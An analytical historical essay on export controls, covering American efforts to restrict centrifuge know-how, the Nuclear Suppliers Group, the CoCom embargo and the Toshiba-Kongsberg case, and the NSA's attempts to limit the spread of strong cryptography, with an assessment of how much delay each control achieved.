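The United States first blocked a centrifuge sale in 1954. Brazil wanted to buy three small machines from a company in West Germany, which was still under Allied occupation. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, shows from declassified papers that the State Department had the occupation authorities refuse the sale as "contrary to U.S. interests". West Germany regained control of its exports soon afterwards, and Brazil had its machines within a few years. By 1960 an American official was calling them "slightly obsolete". The controls delayed the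 purchase, but the machines could have made very little weapons material even without the delay.

Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer captured by the Soviet Union, solved many of the early problems with centrifuges while working there. He later returned to Germany and then worked on an unclassified project at the University of Virginia. He brought the Soviet improvements with him in his memory, as Samuel Slater had done with cotton-spinning technology. In February 1960 the US Atomic Energy Commission told other agencies that twenty countries were capable of building a small centrifuge plant. Its contractor Union Carbide estimated that making weapons material this way would take about five years for a highly industrial country, six and a half for a partly industrial one, and eight for a non-industrial one with outside help.

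Universities and companies in West Germany and the Netherlands were openly doing the leading work outside the Soviet bloc. The United States had no legal power over them, so it used persuasion. In March 1960 the Secretary of State, Christian Herter, raised German exports with the West German foreign minister, who promised to stop them, and in July a team of American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London.

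The Germans had good reasons to hesitate. Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons, and secret nuclear research would look like a breach of that promise. German law did not allow the government to classify research that the British or Dutch left open. Companies might demand compensation. Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, predicted that German industry could tell both governments to "go to hell" because it would suspect an American plot to protect sales of reactor fuel.

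The German officials were receptive, which surprised the Americans. Then someone leaked the talks to *Nucleonics Week*, a trade publication, and a furious German diplomat remarked that if this was American secrecy, his government might be better off without it. In October 1960 the story reached the front pages of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, one of which described the centrifuge as a cheaper way to make an atomic bomb. The effort to hide the technology had led to worldwide publicity for it. The West German government still went ahead with classification, and the Dutch followed in early 1961.

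The result was an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement" between the four governments, which covered only new work because the Germans had already published a good deal. Jacob Kistemaker, the leading Dutch researcher, thought practical know-how might still be worth protecting. John McCone, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, admitted that control might be almost impossible but thought it "worth trying".

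At a closed hearing that August, officials and senators had named China as one of their main worries. Burr notes that they did not know Moscow had already given China the technology. A secret American review in 1967 supported the restrictions but could not rule out that a country would make significant progress from published information alone.

### Pakistan, India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

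Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 1974 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, gained access to secret centrifuge designs belonging to Urenco, a European fuel company. He took the designs to Pakistan, which built an enrichment programme around them. Because the programme needed more than designs, his organisation bought dual-use equipment through front companies and middlemen. It later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

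American pressure may have steered Pakistan towards centrifuges, which were easier to hide than a plutonium plant. Pakistan had wanted to extract plutonium, the other main bomb material, but Washington pressed suppliers not to provide the plant. Nuclear Engineering International suggests that Pakistan may have concentrated on enrichment for this reason.

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test exposed a weakness in relying on each supplier to police its own sales. A buyer refused by one country could go to another, and French and West German companies were competing hard with American ones for reactor contracts.

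Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common rules. The group, later called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published its guidelines in 1978. Members agreed to require inspections for listed nuclear exports and to be cautious about selling plants that could make bomb material. In 1992, after inspectors had discovered how much equipment Iraq had bought abroad, they added controls on dual-use goods. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own licensing laws.

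In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) argues that competition between suppliers offered would-be nuclear states a route to the bomb, and that the United States and the Soviet Union, though Cold War rivals, blocked it by cooperating to restrain that competition. Gheorghe warns that the conditions for such cooperation may be eroding.

### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

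*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) makes the strongest challenge to supply controls, arguing that nearly any country can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, examined 21 national programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

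In a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), Kemp counts twenty countries that acquired centrifuges, seventeen of which began with small, simple machines that export controls do not effectively restrict. Fourteen countries developed such machines without foreign assistance to a level suitable for making weapons. A review by Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, puts the number that did so without outside help at thirteen. Groups of ten to twenty engineers had built prototypes in one to two years. Kemp concludes that technology stopped being a barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary engineering caught up with a design that had hardly changed.

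The counts are good evidence that a determined country with competent engineers can get past the controls, but weaker evidence about other countries. Several of the fourteen were industrial countries, such as Sweden and Italy, and the sample omits any government that never started because it expected to be refused equipment. A working prototype is also an early milestone, since a country must do much more to build a plant with thousands of machines, and more still to build a bomb.

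Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. He accepts that they limit access to higher-performance centrifuges and to other ways to build a bomb, as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports. He also thinks they hindered Libya and possibly Iraq, whose governments were bad at running research programmes.

Montgomery develops this point in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* through the history of Khan's network. Khan had stolen plans for a complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler centrifuge to pursue the stolen design. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that the stolen design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple machines themselves.

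The theft may therefore have slowed Pakistan down, though the comparison is rough, because the countries that finished in two years may have had better engineers. Libya and Iran inherited the same awkward design and struggled to make its parts. Because all the customers depended on foreign suppliers and used similar components, Western intelligence agencies could trace the shipments, and in 2003 they followed one from the factory to a ship bound for Libya. Knowledge of the common design later helped saboteurs damage Iran's machines.

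Export controls contributed to these delays by forcing buyers to use a network that spies could penetrate. They were less effective against North Korea, which chose a better Pakistani design and quickly began making the parts at home. Even so, Khan's help did not bring forward North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, which used plutonium.

Western governments were slow to notice some of these programmes. Lewis, speaking at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, said this was because most Western experts believed until the mid-1990s that centrifuges were too complex for developing countries. Union Carbide had told the US government otherwise in 1960.

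Most countries that learned to build centrifuges have not built nuclear weapons. Kemp attributes this mainly to their ties with the United States and other countries, the absence of a serious threat and the stigma attached to the bomb. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives much of the credit to the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members see a shared benefit in avoiding an arms race with their neighbours. The small number of nuclear-armed states is poor evidence that supply controls work, because many countries without a bomb had the technical means to build one and chose not to.

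## The Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc covered far more goods than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's fairly short list. They included computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines that civilian factories also used. The United States and its allies ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they founded in 1949. Its members were the United States, Japan and nearly all the other NATO countries, and Australia joined in 1989.

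In the early 1950s, NATO decided to rely on better technology to offset the Soviet bloc's larger forces, which made the embargo more important. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), this decision committed the alliance to controlling exports of anything with a significant military use, including dual-use goods.

### How CoCom worked

CoCom was an informal agreement without a treaty. The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) that some governments preferred this arrangement because they wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

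CoCom delegates met in Paris to negotiate three lists, which covered nuclear items, weapons and dual-use goods. Every member had to agree before a restriction took effect, and CoCom kept the lists secret. Each government enforced the restrictions through its own licensing office and customs service. Wrubel (1989) points out in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* that CoCom could not punish a member that failed to enforce them. It had a permanent staff of about a dozen, and until 1976 it had no computer system and no military advisers.

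A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc could ask for an exception, which any other member could block. Each government could decide for itself on items in the less sensitive half of the dual-use list. Governments granted thousands of exceptions a year in the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved. One allowed Bryant Grinder, an American company, to sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance.

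The system could penalise firms that followed the rules. In 1976 the American company Cyril Bath applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused, then changed its mind because French firms were already selling similar machines. But France had never asked CoCom's permission for those sales and would not admit to them, so CoCom rejected the American request.

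Washington pressured the other CoCom members in several ways. Under the Battle Act of 1951, it could cut off aid to a country that let strategic goods through to the Soviet bloc. It was also the only member to require a licence when a foreign buyer resold certain of its goods to another country. Marks notes in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* that the United States used its CoCom veto more than any other member.

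The worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, including those that had already signed contracts. European governments told the firms to carry on, Margaret Thatcher said she had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and the United States eventually backed down. Some Europeans also suspected a commercial motive. In 1984 an internal memo at ICL, a British computer maker, complained of American "technological imperialism" and suggested that the controls served to keep American firms ahead of their Western competitors (Issues in Science and Technology).

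### Why the lists kept growing

CoCom's members meant to block technology with a military use and leave other trade alone. Lind and Mastanduno give three reasons why the embargo lists grew anyway.

Almost any advanced technology could help an army somehow. If CoCom banned supercomputers, the Soviet Union might still get some of the same power by linking many personal computers. In the 1980s the US Defense Department therefore insisted on controlling personal computers, even though anyone could buy them in ordinary shops. Mastanduno uses this example in the Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* to show how a reasonable military argument can produce a rule that nobody can enforce.

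American presidents also used the controls to punish Soviet behaviour that had little to do with technology, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. The allies had agreed to a military embargo and resented its use for other purposes.

Domestic politics also favored keeping items on the control list. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, some rode in trucks built at a factory with Western equipment. The trucks were not advanced, but members of Congress wanted to know why the West had helped to build them. An official who kept an item on the list ran less risk of such questions than one who removed it.

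The American list also grew longer than the one America's allies had accepted. By the late 1980s it had 214 categories of goods, of which only 124 matched CoCom's. In the others, an American firm could lose a sale to a Japanese or German competitor while the Soviet Union still got the goods. Lind and Mastanduno think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members had agreed on a narrow list, and that longer lists later made enforcement harder and gave allies more reason to cheat.

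### From products to know-how

In 1976, when the United States was trying to keep its lead of at least one technological generation, a Defense Department task force considered which exports did most to reduce that lead. J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments, chaired the task force. The Bucy Report concluded that the greatest danger came from know-how, the specific knowledge needed to design and manufacture a product.

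It recommended concentrating on three kinds of export:

- detailed instructions for designing and making something
- "keystone" equipment for manufacturing, inspection and testing
- products that came with sophisticated information about how to operate or apply them

Bucy's task force thought that a rival would gain much less from buying a finished product and taking it apart. A Soviet engineer could work out what an American chip did, but he would still not know how to make thousands without most of them being faulty. Britain had done the opposite in 1824, when it let mechanics emigrate but kept its ban on exporting machines.

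The argument was sound, but Bucy also had an institutional motive. According to Phenomenal World, a magazine of political economy, he wanted the Defense Department, which had lost money and influence after the Vietnam War, to have more say over exports.

The focus on know-how made the lists harder to limit, because civilian and military factories often use the same manufacturing knowledge, though in principle it could have shortened them by freeing many finished products. The Bucy Report itself favoured controls on widely used commercial computers, arguing that familiarity with them would improve the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. The Defense Department then drew up a list of critical technologies that covered fifteen broad areas and eventually ran to 800 pages.

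### The dispute over university research

Concern about know-how soon extended to universities, which publish most of their findings. The CIA listed scientific conferences and exchanges among the legal ways the Soviet Union acquired technology. Jack Verona of the Defense Intelligence Agency called American research a "mother lode" for the Soviets, according to the newspaper article *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says*.

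The US government cut back scientific exchanges with the Soviet Union after the invasion of Afghanistan. In the early 1980s officials also tried to apply export law to conference papers and to foreign students' work in laboratories. Universities objected that science depended on open discussion. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by the former Cornell University president Dale Corson, agreed that the Soviet Union was obtaining a good deal of useful technology, but found that very little of it came through open scientific communication.

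President Reagan largely accepted the universities' case in a 1985 directive, NSDD-189. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, unlike industrial development, design and production, whose results firms usually keep to themselves. The results of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and if national security required secrecy, the government was to classify the work.

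American export rules contain a matching exemption. It covers only the results of research, so a university may still need a licence to send a controlled instrument abroad or to show a foreign researcher a company's confidential designs. Most of what Bucy had worried about remained subject to export controls, since little of the know-how for running a production line appears in journals.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

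CoCom's most famous failure began when John Walker, who sold US Navy secrets to the KGB, revealed that the Americans could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. The Soviet Union then sought machines that could make quieter propellers.

Early in 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines, each two storeys high and able to shape a propeller thirty feet across. They cost $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that guided the machines and the software for designing propellers.

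The machines could cut along nine axes at once, and CoCom's limit was two. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electricity company in Leningrad, and nobody at the ministry questioned this. Kongsberg also told the Norwegian authorities that its computers were for the two-axis model. The equipment went instead to a Leningrad shipyard, where engineers from Japan and Norway made six trips over eighteen months to install it. Toshiba Machine later sold the yard four five-axis machines, which it disguised as drilling equipment.

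Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviet Union similar machines in breach of CoCom's rules. The French government excused the sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limit and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

Published accounts of the affair give conflicting dates, partly because they refer to different events. The main ones fit together as follows.

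| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Soviet buyers approach Wako Koeki |
| 1981 | The firms sign contracts for the nine-axis machines |
| By December 1983 | Two of the nine-axis machines are in place |
| 1983 to 1984 | Toshiba Machine sells and delivers the five-axis machines |
| December 1985 | A Wako Koeki manager reportedly informs CoCom |
| April 1987 | A Detroit newspaper makes the affair public |

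Merton says the sale came to light in 1982, which cannot be right if the first machines were still being installed in 1983. Lind and Mastanduno date the discovery to 1987, when American analysts noticed the advanced propellers. Japanese officials said the Wako Koeki manager had threatened to expose the deal unless someone paid him, and had written to CoCom when nobody did. The Pentagon said it had pieced the story together from several clues. Both accounts may be true, and either way Western governments probably knew something about the sale more than a year before the public did.

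Toshiba's chairman and president resigned over the breach, and Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Members of the US Congress smashed Toshiba radios with hammers, and a 1988 law banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg for three years. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, argues that rivalry with Japan made the response harsher, at a time when Washington was also pressing Japan over its chip industry. It notes that several other serious breaches, including the diversion of an American VAX computer in 1983, drew no comparable reaction.

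It is unclear how much damage the sale did. One Pentagon official said that it had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion on anti-submarine warfare over the next fifteen to twenty years to compensate. Merton dismisses the $30 billion figure because, he says, it was based on the assumption that the United States would have to replace its entire fleet of nuclear submarines. Marks cites an estimate of $8 billion, and King's College London gives a range of $1 billion to $100 billion.

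None of these figures separates the effect of the machines from other causes. The Soviet Union had made its own advances in submarine design, and it could apparently buy similar machines from France. American officials also changed their minds about which equipment mattered, deciding in 1987 that the five-axis machines had made the submarine propellers and the nine-axis ones had made propellers for aircraft carriers. The sale probably helped the Soviet navy, but the claim that it saved seven to ten years is no better supported than the claim about its cost.

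### What the evidence says about delay

Electronics offers a better test of the embargo than propellers, because several officials tried to estimate the American lead.

| Who made the estimate | Period | What it covers | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years |
| Maurice Mountain | 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| Defense Department | Mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4–6 years |
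| CIA | 1986 | Semiconductor industry | 8–9 years |

The estimates are hard to reconcile. They may differ partly because they measured different things, since a country can copy a good chip for a missile long before its factories can produce millions of them. But Mountain's estimate for 1978 does not fit with a lead of ten to twelve years shortly before.

All four figures also measure the size of the American lead, not how much of it the export controls caused. Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's work on the controls, said that they had contributed to the lead, but he had an interest in saying so. If the lead was two to five years, the controls cannot have delayed the Soviet Union by more than five years, unless it would otherwise have overtaken the United States.

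The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet use of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay Soviet progress. His judgement carries more weight than Mountain's because Hanson was not defending his own programme, but it does not indicate even roughly how long the delay was.

The CIA's 1982 report on Soviet acquisition of Western technology, reproduced by the Congressional Research Service (1982), described a national programme that used both legal trade and theft. By then about a thousand KGB officers worldwide were working to steal technology. They bribed customs officials, placed agents in Western firms and set up dummy companies. The CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits.

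A few years later the Defense Department used documents from an engineer inside the KGB to estimate that these efforts had roughly halved the American lead in microelectronics. The documents also showed what Moscow most wanted to acquire, which sometimes allowed the United States to supply it with sabotaged equipment and faulty designs.

If the estimate was right, access to Western technology saved the Soviet Union several years, and a tighter embargo would have held it back for longer. That is indirect evidence that the controls could cause delay, but it doesn't show how much they caused in practice, when so much technology was getting through. The department was also arguing for stricter controls at the time, so it had reason to stress the damage from the leaks.

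Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) are more sceptical in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a Hoover Institution review. They report that even studies designed to find an effect of the controls on Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of a large one. They also note that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, yet the Soviet Union never closed the technology gap. In 1978 the Commerce Department refused fewer than 5 per cent of applications for exports to the Soviet Union.

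The low refusal rate is weak evidence, because firms rarely apply for licences they expect to be refused. The change over time is better evidence, since a decade of easier trade should have brought the Soviet Union much closer to parity if the controls had been its main obstacle. The Defense Department's figures suggest that it did gain ground over roughly that period, though the department attributed the gain to Soviet acquisition efforts in general, including theft.

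### Why the Soviet Union stayed behind

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom's history. Control lists grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. A determined rival can get hold of key technologies despite the controls. And controls cause serious quarrels between allies, even when, as in the Cold War, the allies face a common enemy and trade little with it.

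By one account, the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained. Planners judged factory managers by whether they met their quotas, so a manager who stopped production to install a new process risked missing the quota for little reward. Advances in military laboratories seldom spread to civilian industry. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western production line, Western firms had adopted newer methods.

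Much of the evidence comes from technology that the Soviet Union bought openly. Hanson found that importing chemical plants left Soviet industry dependent on foreign suppliers, and that it did not learn to build its own. Managers at one plant made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify how many hands to use and how many times to turn the valve. Merton reports that years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, many stood unused, and 85 per cent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. Soviet organisations also competed with one another for smuggled goods. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all be trying to get the same IBM computer.

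The embargo did not keep out the chemical plants and photocopiers, so the Soviet experience with them suggests that free trade in chips would not have brought the Soviet Union level with the West either. However, the embargo may have worsened the Soviet Union's poor absorption of technology in the industries it did cover. Levin and colleagues note that Soviet agents often acquired finished products without the knowledge or equipment needed to maintain and build on them. A legal buyer could have asked the manufacturer for training and spare parts, as the Leningrad shipyard did with its illegal purchase.

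Some writers give CoCom much more credit. Marks thinks export controls, along with NATO, may even have been the key factor in the West's victory. He observes that Russia after the fall of the Berlin Wall looked more like America in the early 1950s than a modern Western country. But he also says the Soviet Union chose to isolate itself, starting with Stalin's refusal to take part in the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe. That isolation would have held the country back even without an embargo, so the backwardness Marks describes is weak evidence that the controls worked.

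The Heritage Foundation, arguing for keeping CoCom as the Cold War ended, held that superior American military technology had done perhaps more than anything else to defeat the Soviet Union. Even if that is true, much of that superiority came from American research and industry rather than export controls. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom "worked" for all practical purposes, despite the smuggling. One reason they give is that it was already in place when transistors transformed telecommunications in the 1950s, which reinforced America's early lead. Another is that the Soviet Union had little access to foreign engineers, whose practical knowledge was hard to get otherwise. Yet they too describe enforcement as CoCom's great weakness, and they later concede that its results may have been mixed.

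The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Mastanduno himself thinks controls can help modestly to keep a lead and are worth having if governments keep the lists short. The evidence fits his view better than Marks's. CoCom probably delayed Soviet military electronics by a few years at most, while the Soviet economic system accounted for most of the gap.

### The cost to exporters and the end of CoCom

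In 1987 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the controls cost American exporters $9.3 billion a year, according to IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*. The essay argues that the long-run cost was higher because the rules most restricted the newest products, where American firms had their greatest advantage.

The Pentagon official put the Toshiba damage at no more than $30 billion over fifteen years, or $2 billion a year. Even at that figure, the worst known leak cost the United States much less per year than the controls cost its exporters. The controls may still have been worthwhile, since without them there might have been many more such sales. But restricting goods the Soviet Union could easily buy elsewhere seems to have cost a lot and achieved very little.

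The estimate and the Toshiba scandal came out in the same year and pushed Congress in opposite directions. According to Multinational Monitor (1987), the Academy's report energised those who wanted looser controls, until the scandal set them back. Richard Perle, who had led the Defense Department's campaign for stricter controls, accused the reformers of giving in to "commercial greed". The 1988 law that punished Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg raised the penalties for breaking CoCom's rules but reduced unilateral US controls.

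CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and its members dissolved it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is much looser. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China, and names no target country. Members share a control list and exchange information about their sales, but each decides for itself what to export, and none can veto another's sale. Russia has used its membership to obstruct updates to the list.

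## American attempts to hold back cryptography, 1975 to 2000

The Cold War embargo also covered cryptography, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. For decades this lost exporters few sales, because almost the only customers for good ciphers were governments. In the 1970s banks began to need ciphers for their computers, and university researchers began to study cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government, then spent about 25 years trying to slow the spread of strong ciphers, at first through persuasion and later mainly through export licences.

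### Why public-key cryptography alarmed the NSA

With a traditional cipher, the sender and the receiver use the same secret key, a number that controls how the message is scrambled. They must share this key safely before they can exchange messages. Embassies can send keys by courier, but this is impractical for a shop and its customers.

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who have never met to communicate secretly over a tapped line. In their method, public-key cryptography, each person has a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can unscramble it.

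The following year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised a practical version, known as RSA. A computer can quickly multiply two prime numbers of about a hundred digits each, but nobody knew a practical way to recover the two primes from the result. The user can publish the product as part of the public key and keep the primes secret. After *Scientific American* described the method in August 1977, some 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to an article in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs 2014).

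According to the NSA's declassified history of the period, government cryptographers had found the RSA technique five years earlier and still regarded it as secret. The agency had reviewed Rivest's application for a government research grant but "did not spot the threat" because the wording was so general.

According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the NSA worried that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break, or would learn from open research that their existing ones were weak. It was also protecting American codes. Some of the government's equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and published theory could shorten its useful life.

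### The key length of DES

The NSA had already influenced the first important public cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked companies to propose a cipher for the government's unclassified data. The bureau chose a design from IBM and adopted it as the standard in 1977.

NSA officials disagreed about whether to help IBM with its cipher. A good public cipher might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was listening to the telephone calls of American officials and defence companies on a large scale. It decided to help IBM strengthen the cipher against every attack except brute force (trying every possible key), and to press for a shorter key that would make brute force easier.

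According to the NSA history, the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and it settled with IBM on 56. Removing a bit halves the number of possible keys, so the 56-bit version had 1/256 as many as IBM's original. Most engineers at a 1976 workshop thought that a machine to break the cipher would cost $10 million to $12 million and take years to build, which put it out of reach of most attackers but not of a government.

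Hellman and other critics suspected that the NSA had also built in a hidden weakness. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no tampering, but its *Unclassified Summary* (1978) said the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". In 1979 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, called the claim that the agency had weakened the standard "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs rightly calls this denial misleading, given what the agency had asked of IBM.

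By the early 1990s DES was the most widely used cipher in the world. The NSA's quiet work on the standard therefore affected far more communications than its later attempts to restrain researchers did.

### The 1977 letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 a man named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. He warned that cryptography fell under the arms export regulations and that many of the papers would need government approval. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* magazine discovered that he worked for the NSA.

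The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. The NSA history gives the same account, but adds that he had been promoting the same idea inside the agency, which was considering it along with several others. The researchers had no way of knowing whether he spoke for the government.

Hellman and two of his students were due to present work at the conference. Stanford's lawyer advised them that publication was legal, and told Hellman that the university would defend him if necessary but "can't go to jail for you". The students let Hellman present their papers because the university could more easily defend a professor. The conference went ahead in October and the government took no action.

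In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device that his university had applied to patent. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed it. The office did not explain the order or say how long it would last.

Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy, and the NSA was responsible for the order. The engineers took their story to *Science*, which published it in September 1978. The government lifted the restriction on the scrambler the next month. It had already withdrawn Davida's order in June after protests.

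### Inman's appeal and the voluntary review

Inman had become director the same month Meyer sent his letter. He first sought a law that would let a new government board block the release of sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years. Congress and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls, and the proposal made no progress.

Inman then tried persuasion. He talked with professors at Berkeley for an hour in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf", until a university official asked them to suppose that he was telling the truth about the danger. In January 1979 he gave the first public speech by an NSA director, warning that uncontrolled publication posed "serious dangers to our broad national interests" and asking researchers to help find a compromise.

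The NSA also tried to influence research through funding. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American basic research, that publishing the likely results of two proposals by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security. He suggested they ask the NSA for support instead. Adleman feared his work would end up classified, and the foundation funded both men.

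The American Council on Education, a universities' association, set up a study group in 1980 to settle the dispute over publication. Its members rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no access to secret information and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. They proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency could ask for changes, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, but nobody had to comply. Only Davida dissented, fearing that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

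By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It found security problems in two, and Wallerstein reports that the authors and the agency resolved both. The NSA history says that reviewers requested "very few changes" but gives no total. The arrangement lasted about ten years before it "fell apart", as Inman later put it, because uses of cryptography had multiplied.

The numbers are small partly because the field produced fewer than a hundred papers a year. Nobody can tell from them whether any researcher avoided a sensitive subject or withheld a paper. Still, the review probably caused little delay. Authors sent papers to the NSA while journals were already considering them, whereas Gregory Breit's wartime committee had held physicists' papers back from print. And the most important ideas in public-key cryptography had appeared before the review began.

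### The limit of 40 bits

The government could not stop researchers from publishing, but it could restrict what companies sold abroad. American law treated ciphers as munitions, so an exporter needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. Approval could take months. The exporter also had to name the final customer, and a company that sold software through shops often did not know who that would be. The department could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get a similar product elsewhere.

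In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on an exception. Companies could get quick approval for mass-market software that used one of two approved ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits. In *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study Congress had requested, the National Research Council found no technical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought the number was probably a political compromise.

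A key of n bits is a string of n zeros and ones, so it has 2ⁿ possible values:

40-bit key: 2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion possibilities

56-bit key: 2⁵⁶ ≈ 72,000 trillion possibilities

2⁵⁶ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2¹⁶ = 65,536

There are 65,536 times as many possible 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. In January 1996 a student at MIT broke a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. The machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about 15 days, but it would have needed about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

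Even 40-bit encryption could be a nuisance to the NSA. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) points out that interception equipment must sort messages worth recording from the rest in a fraction of a second. If many people had used weak encryption, the agency would have struggled to pick out the messages it wanted.

The limit also affected Americans. A typical computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build two versions of each product, so it often sold the weaker version at home too. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* says the Clinton administration used export controls in this way to influence domestic products, which it had no power to restrict directly. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the June 2026 order on Anthropic's AI models also affected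 Americans, because the company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones.

### PGP, Bernstein and the end of the controls

The United States was also becoming isolated in restricting encryption exports. According to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* (2005), CoCom decided in 1991 to let its members export mass-market encryption software, and most followed its rules, but the United States kept its own restrictions.

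Around the time of the 40-bit agreement, the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT's publishing house printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily read, so a foreign reader could scan the pages and have a working program. The government did not challenge the book because restricting it would have raised a constitutional question about free speech. By 1999 an international engineering body was developing PGP into an open standard.

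Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the code of a new cipher online without a licence, and argued that the export rules violated the First Amendment. He won in a federal district court and again before an appeals court. The appeals court withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel could hear the case. The government then changed the rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. Bernstein's victories put pressure on the government, but they did not produce a lasting ruling that the controls were unconstitutional.

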